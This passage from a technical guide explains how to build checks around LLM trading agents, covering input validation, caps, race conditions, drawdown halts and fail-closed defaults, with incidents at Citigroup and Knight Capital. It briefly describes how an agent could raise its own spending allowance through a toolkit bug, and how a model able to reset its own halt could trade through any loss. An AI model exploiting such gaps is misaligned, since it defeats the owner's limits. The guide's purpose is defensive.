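*pyscg-0018*, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) guide to safe Python, includes a runnable program that demonstrates this. The program is meant to keep the weight of a package at or below 100. The faulty version accepts five inputs in a row: 100, minus infinity, the largest number Python can store, NaN and −100. Two of its tests look protective but do not catch NaN. One compares the value with the text "NaN", although the code has already converted it to a number. The other checks that the value is a floating-point number, which NaN is. The corrected version checks for NaN, infinity, a negative sign and the limit, in that order, and accepts only the first input.

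Common tools may let NaN and infinity through. The JSON standard has no way to write either value, but Python's JSON parser accepts both by default. Many Python developers then pass the result to Pydantic, a library that checks data against declared types. According to Pydantic's *Standard library types*, a number field also allows NaN and infinity unless the developer turns this off. Pydantic does reject NaN in at least one case where a limit is present, since Debian's *test_float.py*, a file of tests for the library, checks for an error when a field with a "less than" limit receives NaN. The danger is therefore greatest when a field is declared as a plain number and the developer's own code checks the limit later.

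Negative numbers pass a maximum check even more easily. MITRE's *CWE-839*, an entry in the US non-profit's catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a bank program that checks only that a withdrawal is below $350. A withdrawal of −$500 passes, and subtracting it adds $500 to the account. In the example account, an order for −2,000 shares has a notional value of −$300,000, well under $10,000. If the broker's software treats a negative quantity as a sale, the agent has sold $300,000 of shares that the account doesn't own. MITRE corrects this by testing a minimum as well as a maximum.

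MITRE also suggests using number types that cannot be negative, but the program must convert the value before checking it. Otherwise −20 passes the maximum check and may then become 4,294,967,276 because of how computers store negative whole numbers.

The limit can be wrong as well as the value. Zhang and Li found such a case in AllPath, their personal trading agent, in August 2026. A strategy for buying Nvidia shares in stages allowed further purchases only while the position's weight was below a cap. One cap was 12, meaning 12%, but the program calculated weights as fractions, such as the strategy's target of 0.2. Even a weight of 1, the whole account, is below 12, so the condition was always true and the cap never applied. The agent's nightly review found the mistake and proposed caps of 0.16 and 0.2, which the operator approved.

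Mistakes of this kind are hard to notice because they have no visible effect at first. Suppose the owner of the example account enters the 10% drawdown halt as 10, while the code calculates drawdown as a fraction. Drawdown cannot exceed 1 in an account that never borrows, so the halt never triggers, and trading looks normal until the account falls 10% and trading continues. Entering 0.10 in code that works in percent would instead halt trading after a fall of 0.1%, or $100, which the owner would probably notice on the first day.

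A program can guard against this by checking each limit when it loads. A cap on a weight must lie between 0 and 1, so the program would reject 12. Testing the validator with cases it should reject also helps. A test with a made-up position worth half the account would have revealed AllPath's error, because the rule would have allowed another purchase.

Prices and balances need the same checks as the model's own numbers. AllPath's price feed once returned a previous closing price that was not a finite number. Code that checked incoming data caught it, and Zhang and Li concluded that failing loudly is better than silently comparing a value with NaN. In the example, a NaN quote would make the gap between the order's price and the market price NaN, so a test that rejects orders with a gap above 5% would pass every price. The pseudocode avoids this by checking that the quote is finite and positive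 before using it.

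## Where to set a limit and what to do when a value exceeds it

Suppose an intended order is worth *x* and an error multiplies it by a factor *f*. An upper limit *L* blocks the wrong order only if

*f* × *x* > *L*

The example account's $10,000 cap allows a tenfold error on a $500 order, which gives $5,000, but blocks the same error on a $2,000 order, which gives $20,000. Dividing the cap by the intended order size gives the multiple an error must exceed to be blocked, which is 20 for a $500 order and 2.5 for a $4,000 one.

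The table illustrates the effect for a hypothetical trading agent that makes tenfold, hundredfold and thousandfold errors in the proportions Atta-Duncan counted (about 36%, 26% and 37%). The errors always make the order too large, and the intended orders are spread evenly between $500 and $4,000. The proportions come from word problems, so the percentages are not a forecast for real orders. The table also includes a smaller mistake, an order of twice the intended size.

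| Cap on one order | Power-of-ten errors blocked | Doubled orders blocked | Correct orders blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 100% | 86% | 57% |
| $3,000 | 100% | 71% | 29% |
| $5,000 | 100% | 43% | 0% |
| $10,000 | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| $20,000 | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| $50,000 | 64% | 0% | 0% |

The $10,000 cap stops every hundredfold and thousandfold error and misses only tenfold errors on orders of up to $1,000. Lowering the cap below $5,000 doesn't stop any more power-of-ten errors. It stops more doubled orders, but also blocks many correct ones.

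A $5,000 cap looks better than a $10,000 cap here because none of the assumed orders exceeds $4,000, but in practice the owner may sometimes want a larger order. Suppose one order in 100 is a correct order between $5,000 and $10,000, and one in 1,000 contains a power-of-ten error. Over 10,000 orders, lowering the cap to $5,000 would then block 100 correct orders and catch about 0.5 more errors on average. Those errors are also fairly cheap, since each buys at most $9,000 more stock than intended, which the agent can sell again at the cost of fees and any price change in between.

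*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) tested in simulation how limits affect returns when there are no gross errors to catch. A rule-based agent traded three artificial assets under different limits on turnover and on the share of the portfolio that one position could take. The average return was 24% with a maximum position of 20%, 42% at 35% and 46% at 50%. The agent's signals were profitable in these markets, so smaller positions meant smaller gains. On real prices from 2021 to 2026, the agent earned more with limits than without (13.6% against 7.5%), but it earned less with limits when returns were averaged over four overlapping two-year periods. Returns alone are therefore a poor guide to setting a limit meant to catch errors.

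*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 make a market, which means offering to buy and to sell at the same time. Checks on the model's orders reduced its completed two-way trading by about 15%. Of the 89 orders the checks rejected, 63 broke a rule against quoting at more than two price levels on one side, 16 would have traded with the agent's own orders, and only 9 exceeded the cap on total quantity, so raising that cap would have recovered little of the lost trading. An owner who records which rule rejected each order can see which limit is worth loosening.

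### Hard and soft limits at Citigroup

Using two limits can ease the trade-off. The owner of the example account could keep the hard cap at $10,000 and add a soft limit at $5,000, above which the system asks for confirmation. Citigroup's London trading arm had both kinds of limit on May 2, 2022, when a trader's typing error led to $189 billion of unwanted sell orders reaching a trading algorithm. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined the firm, and each published its findings in a *Final Notice* (2024).

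The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The order screen had one field for an amount of money and another for a number of share index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so this created a basket of orders in 349 stocks worth about $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

The trader checked the total in a field that multiplied the number of units by the index's previous closing price. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price. The field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

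| What the limit applied to | Level | Type | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the order in one stock | $2 billion | Hard | With the share limit below, blocked 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Number of shares in one stock | 200 million | Hard | As above |
| Value of the order in one stock | $50 million | Soft | Trader overrode it |
| Order in one stock as a share of its average daily volume | 30% | Soft | Trader overrode it |
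| Value of the whole basket | $100 million | Soft | Warning gave no value because price data was missing; trader overrode it |
| Value of the whole basket | None in London; $4 billion in New York | Hard | Would have blocked everything |
| Order in one stock as a share of its average daily volume | None for orders sent to the algorithm; 95% for orders sent directly to market | Hard | Would have blocked everything |

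The system listed 711 warnings in a single window, which showed 18 at a time. The trader could cancel the whole basket or, without scrolling, override every soft warning with one click, and chose to override. Another window then showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The algorithm's own checks refused seven orders and later suspended 242 more. The algorithm still sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed an unexpected position in another system and cancelled the rest, 14 minutes after placing the order. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade. The Bank of England, of which the PRA is part, says the two fines totalled £61.6 million.

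The catch condition explains why the $2 billion limit let so much through. With an error factor of about 7,600, the limit could block an order only if the trader had meant to sell more than roughly $260,000 of that stock, and the average intended amount was $166,000. Three days after the incident, Citigroup cut this limit to $250 million, which lowered the threshold to about $33,000, and introduced the two missing hard limits. The new limit for a whole basket, $4 billion, is still 69 times the intended sale. A tenfold error would have produced a $580 million basket, which is below that limit, so only the soft limits might have stopped it.

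### What to measure a limit against

Citigroup set limits based on money, number of shares and trading volume. Each type of limit behaves differently when prices fall suddenly, which is also when an agent's orders are most likely to change. The levels below are examples for the $100,000 account.

| Kind of limit | Example | In a market shock |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | $10,000 per order | Stays at $10,000, which is 14% of the account if its value falls to $70,000 |
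| Share of the account | 10% of its value per order | Falls to $7,000 in the same case |
| Share of average volume | 1% of the shares traded on an average day | Hardly changes on the first day, even if most buyers have left |
| Share of market depth | Twice the quantity on offer at the best prices | Shrinks within seconds and may block a sale the owner needs |
| Multiple of past orders | Three times the largest order of the last 90 days | Too low if the owner needs to sell a large position at once |
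| Price band | Within 5% of the latest quote | Blocks correct orders if prices move faster than the quote updates |

A limit set as a fixed amount is the easiest to test and needs no outside data except a price, but someone must remember to change it as the account grows or shrinks. A percentage limit adjusts automatically, but a wrong balance or price also changes it. If a faulty feed values the account at $1 million, a 10% limit becomes $100,000, whatever the account is really worth.

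Limits based on the market matter little for $3,000 of a heavily traded stock, but much more for a small company's shares. Nandi and colleagues capped both single orders and total quantity at twice the market depth. Their code checks the depth only when the agent submits an order. If other traders later withdraw, an order still waiting in the market can then exceed the limit, but it keeps its original size. Code that rechecks waiting orders would catch this.

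When a limit is calculated from past orders, a mistaken order that gets through can raise it. For example, if the limit is three times the largest past order, and that order was $4,000, the limit is $12,000. A mistaken order for $9,000 would pass and raise the limit to $27,000. Using a multiple of the median order mostly avoids this problem, because a single order hardly moves the median. A fixed ceiling also stops the limit from drifting above a set amount over many months.

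Firms can be tempted to widen price bands in a crisis and leave them wide. Citigroup's algorithm suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. In March 2020, as the pandemic made markets more volatile, staff raised that percentage from 5% to 15%. According to the FCA, nobody reviewed the setting again until after the 2022 incident, during which the algorithm suspended only eight orders. An expiry date on the wider setting would have forced a review.

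Firms also need to control who can change a limit. The PRA describes another Citigroup system in which traders changed a maximum order value about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. They raised the value in 31 of those changes.

For options, even a well-chosen cap on the order's value can miss the risk. Wang and Saxena describe an agent that sells a put, which obliges it to buy 100 shares at $100 each if the put's buyer chooses, and buys another put at $95 as protection. The agent can lose at most $400 on the pair. Without the second put, it could lose up to $9,900, even though it would have bought less. A limit on the largest possible loss is more useful, but only 4 of the 22 order-placing systems they examined compute and enforce one before the trade.

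### Rejecting, reducing, asking and halting

When a value exceeds a hard limit, the simplest response is to reject the order and return an error to the model. If the error gives only the $10,000 maximum, a model that wrote 2,000 shares instead of 20 may try 66, the most that fits under the cap at $150 a share. The error should also include an instruction to recalculate the quantity from the original request.

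Code that automatically reduces an order to the limit would make the same mistake every time. The 2,000 shares would become 66, still more than three times the intended 20. The breach shows that the quantity is too large, but not what it should be or whether the rest of the order is right, and a model that garbled one field may have garbled others.

Reducing the number is more reasonable when it reflects a preference that is merely too strong. In Xue's simulation, the agent chooses what fraction of the portfolio to put in each asset, and the check trims fractions that are too high. Trimming helped keep the orders executable. The simulated broker rejected an average of 62 orders per run with the check off and 22 with it on.

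Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, combine both responses in Raven-Agent, which trades contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A model estimates the probability *p* of the event, and code compares it with the contract's price *q*. With an account of value *W*, the stake is

¼ × max(0, (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)) × *W*

This is a quarter of the stake the Kelly rule gives, because *p* is only an estimate. The code reduces the stake if the market is too thin or the stake exceeds a cap for that round of trading. It then rejects any order that would still break limits on the trade, the account's total exposure or the amount staked on one event.

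Because code calculates the stake, a large stake usually reflects a confident forecast rather than an extra zero. But the model also generates the probability used in that calculation. Suppose a contract costs $0.50 and the model estimates a probability of 0.09 but outputs 0.90. For a $100,000 account, the formula gives a stake of $20,000, which a $10,000 cap would cut in half. The reduced order would pass every later size check, even though the correct stake is zero.

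Developers can limit this danger by trimming only orders that are slightly over the cap. An order for $10,400 may be a sensible one that a price change pushed over the cap, but a price change can't explain an order for $300,000. The code could trim orders up to 10% over the cap, reject larger ones, and log the original value in both cases.

Asking a person works best in the range where a large order might be correct. However, a warning that appears often is easy to dismiss, as the Citigroup case shows. In a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader closed the same warning window and sent orders with unintended price limits, later explaining that the window often appeared because of problems with market data. Internal reviews that year had also found that managers in another part of the equities business did not monitor how often traders overrode soft limits. For the example account, a better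 prompt would state one fact, such as "This order is 100 times your usual size", and no answer would count as a refusal.

Halting all trading is appropriate when the breach suggests that the system is faulty, because the next order will probably be wrong too. In May 2021 a Citigroup system generated more than a million orders in one stock, at about 600 a second. A software bug had switched off its checks on duplicates, volume and price, so monitoring staff received no alert, and the exchange noticed first. A separate program that counts orders and stops the agent after an unusual number would not depend on those checks.

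A halt should leave a way to reduce risk. Nandi and colleagues always let the agent cancel its orders, and Raven-Agent's drawdown halt blocks only new positions. If a halt also blocks cancellations, the agent cannot withdraw an order already in the market, and that order can still execute.

### When a check cannot run

A validator also needs a rule for when it cannot check an order, for example because the price feed is down or the code crashes. It *fails closed* if it then blocks the order and *fails open* if it lets the order through.

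Citigroup's systems responded to missing data in two different ways on the same morning. The soft limit on the basket could not calculate a total without market data, so it displayed a message saying so, which the trader could override along with the other messages. The algorithm refused seven orders worth $7 billion because data was missing or markets were closed for the holiday.

When a check crashes, rejecting the order (failing closed) is the safer default if the order would open or enlarge a position. The owner of the example account may miss a good purchase, but that loss is usually small compared with what an unchecked $300,000 order could lose. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) uses the opposite default for checks on an airline-booking agent, so that a bug in a check doesn't block valid requests. That can be reasonable where false rejections are the greater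 worry, but it removes the protection when an input the developers didn't expect crashes the check.

Blocking an order can itself cause losses. In May 2018 a client asked Citigroup to move a holding from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff split the purchase and got 2 million shares through before the closing auction ended, but did not see in time that the sale had failed too. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. A validator should therefore accept or reject linked orders together. The same applies to the pair of puts, where rejecting only the protective one would leave the larger risk in place.

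Failing closed can also trap the owner in a falling position, because a validator that needs a quote will block every sale if the price feed goes down during a crash. The validator can fall back on a check that needs no price, which allows the agent to sell a stock as long as the order plus any pending sales does not exceed the number of shares the account holds. This check can still let through a mistaken sale of 200 shares instead of 20, but it prevents the account from selling shares it does not own.

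## Limits on total exposure and drawdown

A cap on each order doesn't limit how much an agent buys in total. Suppose the agent in the example account orders $3,000 of shares, the broker accepts the order, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent treats the order as failed and sends it again. If this repeats until the agent has sent ten orders, the account buys $30,000 of shares. Each order is under the $10,000 cap and has the right unit, price and amount, so a validator that checks one order at a time accepts all ten.

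Retry loops are a familiar fault in agents. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 110 public reports and feature requests about agents that overspent on model usage or had no way to limit it. Retry loops formed the largest group, with 27 entries from 12 software frameworks. Khan searched for terms such as "infinite loop" and "runaway", so the collection does not show how common the fault is. Two people sorted the entries independently and agreed only moderately on the groups.

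Limiting the number of attempts can still allow large total spending. In one of Khan's tests, spending reached up to about 14 times a dollar cap under frameworks that counted steps instead of money. A trading agent limited to ten trades a day of up to $10,000 each can still buy $100,000 of shares in one day.

A much larger failure of this kind cost the US broker Knight Capital more than $460 million on August 1, 2012. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes Knight's router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Old code in the router once counted the shares it bought and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this count to another part of the program and did not retest the old code, which it no longer used. A faulty update in 2012 reactivated the old code on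 one of eight servers. That server received 212 customer orders and kept sending smaller orders to exchanges after the customer orders were complete. In 45 minutes Knight bought and sold 397 million shares in more than 4 million transactions.

The average transaction was about 100 shares, so a size limit on single orders would have rejected few. Knight had limits on totals, but none could stop an order. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but no system enforced it automatically. Staff watched positions on a screen that did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Some trading groups had position limits, but these did not count orders still waiting in the market.

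### Running totals

To prevent this, a validator keeps running totals and tests each order against the total it would create. For exposure, the test is

*P* + *O* + *x* ≤ cap

where *P* is the market value of the positions, *O* is the most that open purchase orders could still cost, and *x* is the most that the new order could cost. If the example account starts empty and the agent keeps sending its $3,000 order, sixteen orders pass and bring the total to $48,000. The validator rejects the seventeenth because it would exceed the $50,000 cap.

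That is still fifteen more orders than the owner wanted. A tighter limit over a period of time stops the loop sooner. If the owner allows $12,000 of purchases in any 24 hours, the validator rejects the fifth order.

| Running total | Example limit | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions plus open purchases | $50,000 | Purchases that build up over weeks | Repeated buying and selling |
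| Purchases in the last 24 hours | $12,000 | A retry loop, after four orders of $3,000 | Smaller purchases every day |
| Orders in the last minute | 5 | A fast loop, whatever the order size | A loop that runs once an hour |
| Positions in one stock | $15,000 | Too much money in one company | Several stocks that fall together |

A limit on one total can catch what a limit on another misses. An agent that buys and sells the same shares all day never exceeds the exposure cap, because each sale frees the allowance that the purchase used. It still pays fees and the gap between buying and selling prices on every round trip, and only a limit on purchases or orders over time would stop it.

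Total exposure must be the sum of purchases and short sales, not the difference between them. A short sale is a sale of borrowed shares, which loses money when the price rises. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Subtracting the short sales gives only $350 million, whereas adding them gives $6.65 billion that could gain or lose value as the market moves.

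The effect of a daily limit also depends on its time window. *APEX* (2026), a payment system for agents that buy access to online services, blocks a request if it would push the day's spending over a daily budget. With a budget per calendar day, an agent can spend the full amount just before midnight and again just after. Matrix Executions (2022), a broker that describes its controls for the SEC's market access rule, also resets its daily total overnight. The reset does little harm while the stock market is closed, but crypto markets trade through the night. A window that always covers the last 24 hours prevents an agent from using two days' budgets around the reset.

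Running totals catch a retry loop late, so it is better to detect the retries themselves. Code can give each intended trade an identifier and reject a second order that carries the same one. An identical order with a new identifier would then count as a new decision. The check works only if code creates the identifier once and reuses it for every retry. If the model generates a new decision to buy without accounting for its last purchase, the order gets a new identifier, and only the running totals can stop it.

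A validator can also restrict the sequence of actions. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to refund someone who sent money last week. A rule that checks only tool names would let the agent send any amount to anyone. In Sapien, a language model writes a policy from the user's request before the agent reads any outside data, and code then enforces it. The policy can require the agent to list recent transactions first, and then to send money only to a sender, and in an amount, from that list. If the policy allows one payment in the sequence, a second, identical payment fails.

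Splitting an order can also get around a limit, even when the software works correctly. Nandi and colleagues note that a check on single orders may reject an order for 60 lots but accept six orders for 10 lots each.

### When two orders arrive together

A check against a running total can fail if the agent sends two orders at nearly the same time. Suppose the account has $46,000 of exposure and two parts of the agent each propose a $3,000 purchase. Both checks read $46,000, calculate $49,000, and pass. The exposure then becomes $52,000, which is over the limit, even though the arithmetic in each check was correct. Programmers call this a *race* because the result depends on which step happens first.

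Khan reproduced the fault with three simultaneous calls to Claude Haiku 4.5 that shared a spending cap of 60 units, each a thousandth of a cent. Each call cost 23 units. The program checked the cap before each call but recorded the cost only after the reply, so all three calls passed while the recorded spending was still zero. Together they cost 69 units. This happened in all 30 trials, but the trials were nearly identical, so they show how the fault occurs, not how often it would occur in practice.

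The fix is to make the check and the update *atomic*, meaning that no other order can come between them. The validator must also count the order before sending it:

```
with lock:
    require positions + reserved + order.max_cost <= MAX_EXPOSURE
    reserved = reserved + order.max_cost
    save(order, reserved)
send(order)

when shares fill:           move their value from reserved to positions
when the order is cancelled: release what remains
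when no reply arrives:       keep the reservation and ask the broker
```

The lock lets only one order at a time run the indented lines. In the example, the first order reserves $3,000, so the total is $49,000 when the second order is checked, and the second order fails. Locking only the check would not help, because the second order could still be checked using the old total before the first had reserved anything.

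*Agent libOS* (2026), a system for controlling what agents can do on a computer, separates these two steps. Its preliminary check rejects a request that cannot fit within the limit but reserves nothing. Before sending a request, the system reserves the most that the request could use, and afterwards it records the actual amount. If it is unclear whether the request went through, and no better measurement exists, the system counts the maximum as used. A trading validator should treat an unconfirmed order the same way, because the broker may have filled it. The validator should also save the reservation to disk, since a crash would otherwise erase it while the order is still in the market.

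The reserved amount has to be the most the order could cost. For a limit order, that is the quantity times the limit price, plus fees. A market order has no limit price, so the validator needs to add a margin to the latest quote. For services that may charge slightly more than an agreed limit, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) similarly calls for reserving the limit plus the tolerance.

Reserving too much can block calls that would have fit under the cap. When Khan added a lock and reserved 31 units for each call, no trial exceeded the cap of 60, but only one of the three calls went through. Two calls would have used only 46 units, but reserving for both would have taken 62.

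A lock inside one program does not protect against a second copy of the agent on another computer. Either both copies must send their orders through one validator, or the owner must divide the allowance between them. *Concordat* (2026), a toolkit for building agents, divides the allowance. When one agent hands work to another, the toolkit subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first's, so the two cannot spend the same money. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by giving another agent a negative one.

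Similar races can affect human approval. Zhang and Li report that a review during AllPath's development caught one such race that could have executed the same order twice.

### Measuring drawdown

An exposure cap limits how much can be at risk, but an agent can stay under it and lose a little every week. A drawdown limit measures the accumulated loss. If *M* is the highest value the account has reached and *W* is its current value, the drawdown is

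(*M* − *W*) / *M*

If the example account reaches $100,000 and then falls to $94,000, its drawdown is 6%. If it recovers to $97,000, the drawdown shrinks to 3%, but *M* stays at $100,000 until the account exceeds it.

The drawdown calculation must include losses on positions that are still open. Otherwise an agent could hold every losing position and sell only the profitable ones, and the calculated drawdown would stay at zero.

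Deposits and withdrawals also distort the drawdown figure. If the owner withdraws $10,000 at the high, *W* drops to $90,000 and the 10% halt triggers without any trading loss. If losses have instead reduced the account to $91,000 and the owner deposits $10,000, the new value of $101,000 counts as a new high and the drawdown returns to zero. The code can avoid both errors by changing *M* in the same proportion as the deposit or withdrawal changes *W*.

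Because *M* never falls by itself, one erroneously high price can distort the drawdown even after the price is corrected. Suppose the account holds 20 shares of XYZ at $150.40 and the price feed briefly reports $1,504. The account then appears to be worth about $127,000. When the correct price returns, the program calculates a drawdown of 21% and stops trading. The validator should therefore check prices before it updates *M*, and the owner needs a way to correct *M*.

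Published trading agents often have no limits on total exposure or drawdown. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined the public code of seven academic systems and found that none enforces a loss limit, position cap or drawdown limit outside the model. In TradingAgents, the only stop-loss level is a field that the model fills in for its report. QuantAgent's code leaves out a stop-loss that its paper describes. The systems are research prototypes with no connection to a broker, so the missing limits become dangerous when someone connects one to a real account.

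### Limiting exposure before the loss

A halt based on current drawdown acts only after the loss has occurred. If the account is at $94,000 after a high of $100,000, the 10% halt sets a floor of $90,000, which leaves $4,000 of permitted loss. The agent holds $50,000 of shares, which the exposure cap allows. Overnight the company reports bad news, and the shares open 12% lower. The position loses $6,000, the account falls to $88,000, and the drawdown rises from 6% to 12%. The halt triggers correctly, but the account is already $2,000 below the floor.

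Checking the account every second would not have helped, because the shares did not trade at any price in between. To keep the account above the floor, the validator has to limit exposure before the price falls.

Suppose the owner assumes that the positions could fall by at most a fraction *m* before the agent can act again. With exposure *E*, the largest loss is *mE*, and the account would then be worth *W* − *mE*. If *d* is the drawdown at which trading halts, the floor is (1 − *d*)*M*. The account stays at or above the floor if

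*W* − *mE* ≥ (1 − *d*)*M*

Rearranging gives the rule for the validator:

*mE* ≤ *W* − (1 − *d*)*M*

The right-hand side is the *cushion*, the amount the account can still lose. In the example, the cushion is $94,000 − 0.9 × $100,000 = $4,000. With an assumed worst fall of 12%, exposure can be at most $4,000 ÷ 0.12, or about $33,300. The $50,000 position was therefore too large before the bad news arrived.

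*On Control of Drawdown* (Hsieh, 2026) proves a general version of this rule that also covers trading costs and multiple assets. An account stays within the drawdown limit after every move in the assumed range if and only if it meets the rule's condition. Gains need no separate test, because if the account rises above *M*, the new value becomes the high and the drawdown is zero.

The simplest way to estimate the worst loss across several positions is to multiply each one by its own assumed worst move and add the results. For a short position, the worst move is a rise. The sum assumes that every position has its worst day at the same time, which is cautious on most days but less so in a crash.

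The table applies the rule to the example account, with a high of $100,000 and an assumed fall of 12%.

| Account value | Cushion | Exposure allowed by the rule | Limit once the $50,000 cap applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $10,000 | $83,300 | $50,000 |
| $96,000 | $6,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| $94,000 | $4,000 | $33,300 | $33,300 |
| $92,000 | $2,000 | $16,700 | $16,700 |
| $90,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

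The fixed cap is the tighter limit until the account falls to $96,000. Below that, the rule reduces exposure quickly, even though the account has lost only a few percent.

Hsieh's guarantee requires the condition to hold at every step, so the agent may have to sell shares after a loss. Suppose the account is at $94,000 with $33,300 of shares, and the shares fall 6%. The account drops to about $92,000, where the rule allows only $16,700 of exposure. The shares are still worth about $31,300, so the agent would have to sell almost half of them. If the validator applies the rule only to new purchases, it forces no sale, and the rule protects the account against the next bad move but not a series of them. In this example, a further fall of 12% would take the account to about $88,200 and the drawdown to nearly 12%.

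A fixed fraction of the account gives even less protection unless it is very small. Hsieh shows that to guarantee a drawdown limit *d* over *N* periods, an agent that holds constant proportions must limit its worst loss in each period to 1 − (1 − *d*)<sup>1/*N*</sup> of the account. For a 10% limit over 21 trading days, that is 0.5% a day. If the stock could fall 12% in a day, the agent could hold only about $4,200 of it in a $100,000 account. The cushion rule allows far more at the start because it cuts exposure after losses. Hsieh traces the idea to 1993 work by Grossman and Zhou.

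The rule depends on the assumed worst move. With $33,300 of shares, a fall of 20% costs about $6,700 and takes the drawdown to 12.7%. If the owner had assumed a 20% fall, the rule would have allowed only $20,000 of exposure. For ordinary shares, only an assumed fall of 100% is certain to be large enough, and it would limit exposure to the $4,000 cushion. Short positions have no such safe assumption, because a price can rise without limit.

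Past prices are an imperfect guide to *m*. Hsieh illustrates the method with daily returns from January 2015 to July 2026 for two funds, one of US stocks and one of long-term government bonds. The simulations compare returns under the rule, but they draw on the same 2,910 days that define the worst case. No simulated day can be worse than the assumption, so they cannot test whether the assumed range is wide enough. The sample excludes, for example, the US stock market's fall of about 20% on October 19, 1987. An owner could base *m* on the worst fall on record for similar stocks, plus a margin, but the agent would then trade less.

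### What a halt allows and who ends it

A halt should still let through orders that reduce risk, so the code has to recognise them. For shares the account owns, the earlier check against the number held is enough, but for options, whether an order is a buy or a sell doesn't reliably show whether it reduces risk. In the pair of puts described earlier, selling the protective one would raise the largest possible loss from $400 to $9,900, even though it closes a position. The validator has to calculate the largest possible loss with and without the order, and accept the order only if it lowers that loss. AllPath's rule is simpler, since its value caps never block an order that closes an option position, but its agent can only hold options it has bought.

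Other limits can also leave positions unprotected. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes agents that open a position and then set a trigger to close it if the price moves too far. In one 48-hour window, 24 of 35 new positions had no such trigger because the agents had reached a quota on triggers. The paper recommends opening and protecting a position with a single order, so that the position isn't opened if the trigger can't be set.

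Someone outside the agent has to end a drawdown halt. If the model could end it, it could keep trading through any loss by giving itself a new loss allowance each time. AllPath has a drawdown breaker that, once triggered, makes the agent's changes to its own strategies again require human approval until a person resets the breaker, but no drawdown has ever triggered it.

To resume trading after a halt, the owner has to lower *M*, usually to the account's current value. If the account is at $90,000 and *M* is still $100,000, the drawdown is still 10%, so the halt triggers again at once. The cushion is also zero, so the forward-looking rule allows no purchases. Lowering *M* to $90,000 permits another 10% loss, down to $81,000. After a second reset the floor is $72,900, 27% below the original high. An owner who resets the halt after each loss therefore has no firm limit on the total loss. To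 set one, the program can also keep the original high and stop trading permanently at a second, lower floor, such as $80,000.

A timed reset has the same weakness and also removes the review. A short automatic pause makes more sense after a sudden market move, when the aim is to wait for better prices or information.

### Stopping or selling

A halt that only blocks purchases leaves existing positions exposed to further falls. In the example, the shares are worth $44,000 after the 12% gap. Another 12% fall would cost $5,280 and take the drawdown to 17%. Selling everything when the halt triggers prevents further losses, but it also makes the existing loss permanent, even if the price later recovers. Nor does selling recover the loss from the gap, because the order fills at the new, lower price.

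Automatic selling is more dangerous when many agents follow the same rule. Wang and Saxena tested this in a simulated market for a single stock. They measured how three language models reacted to price falls and news, then simulated hundreds of agents with the same tendencies. In one scenario, a large outside sale pushed the price down 9.2%. With 400 agents that had the DeepSeek model's tendencies and no controls, the fall deepened to 17.3%. When a hard limit stopped each agent from trading after a 3% loss, the fall was again 9.2%.

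The researchers then replaced the halt with a stop-loss, an order that sells once the loss reaches the same 3%. The price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. The first sales lowered the price, which pushed other agents past their own thresholds and triggered more sales. Wang and Saxena conclude that a limit in a population of agents should halt trading rather than trigger sales.

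They also tested whether a halt would trap investors when the bad news was true. In the test, the stock's real value fell by 8%, and agents without controls sold until the price was 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value. Their investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind someone who held the shares. With the loss limit and an automatic pause after sharp falls, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

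The simulation favours holding, however, because the stock's value changes at most once and other traders always buy when the price is below that value. A real company can keep getting worse for months. The collapse also happens only when many agents sell the same stock, and one owner's $50,000 sale would hardly move the price of a large company. For a single account without borrowed money, a reasonable default is to block purchases, notify the owner and let the owner decide whether to sell. Automatic selling is easier to justify for short positions or borrowed money, where waiting for the owner's answer could cost more than the account holds.

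In one test, forced selling had a very small benefit. *FinRL-DeepSeek Risk-First Architecture Structural Constraints for LLM-Driven Trading Agents* (2026) describes an agent that learned to trade Nasdaq stocks by trial and error, with DeepSeek-V3 reading the news. The new design added a circuit breaker in ordinary code that forced the agent to sell. *Maximum drawdown*, the largest drawdown at any point in the test, fell from 58.37% to 56.09%, while returns increased. An account that peaked at $100,000 would have fallen to $43,910 instead of $41,630.

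The result does not show what the circuit breaker contributed, because the design also added a filter meant to discard unreliable output from the language model and a training penalty for dangerous exposure. The breaker may have produced all or none of the improvement, or it may have made the drawdown worse while the other two parts more than made up for it. Separating the effects would require a run with the breaker alone and another with everything except the breaker.

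Despite the improvement, the account still fell 56%. A rule that sold everything at a 10% drawdown and kept the agent out of the market until a person reset it would have kept the drawdown near 10%, apart from price gaps. The breaker must therefore have triggered much later, allowed the agent to buy again after selling, or responded to something other than the account's total drawdown.

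## Results from agents run behind fixed checks

The owner can easily test whether a limit holds by sending orders above it and seeing whether any get through. Testing whether the limit improves results requires running the same agent with and without it, and few trading studies have done that.

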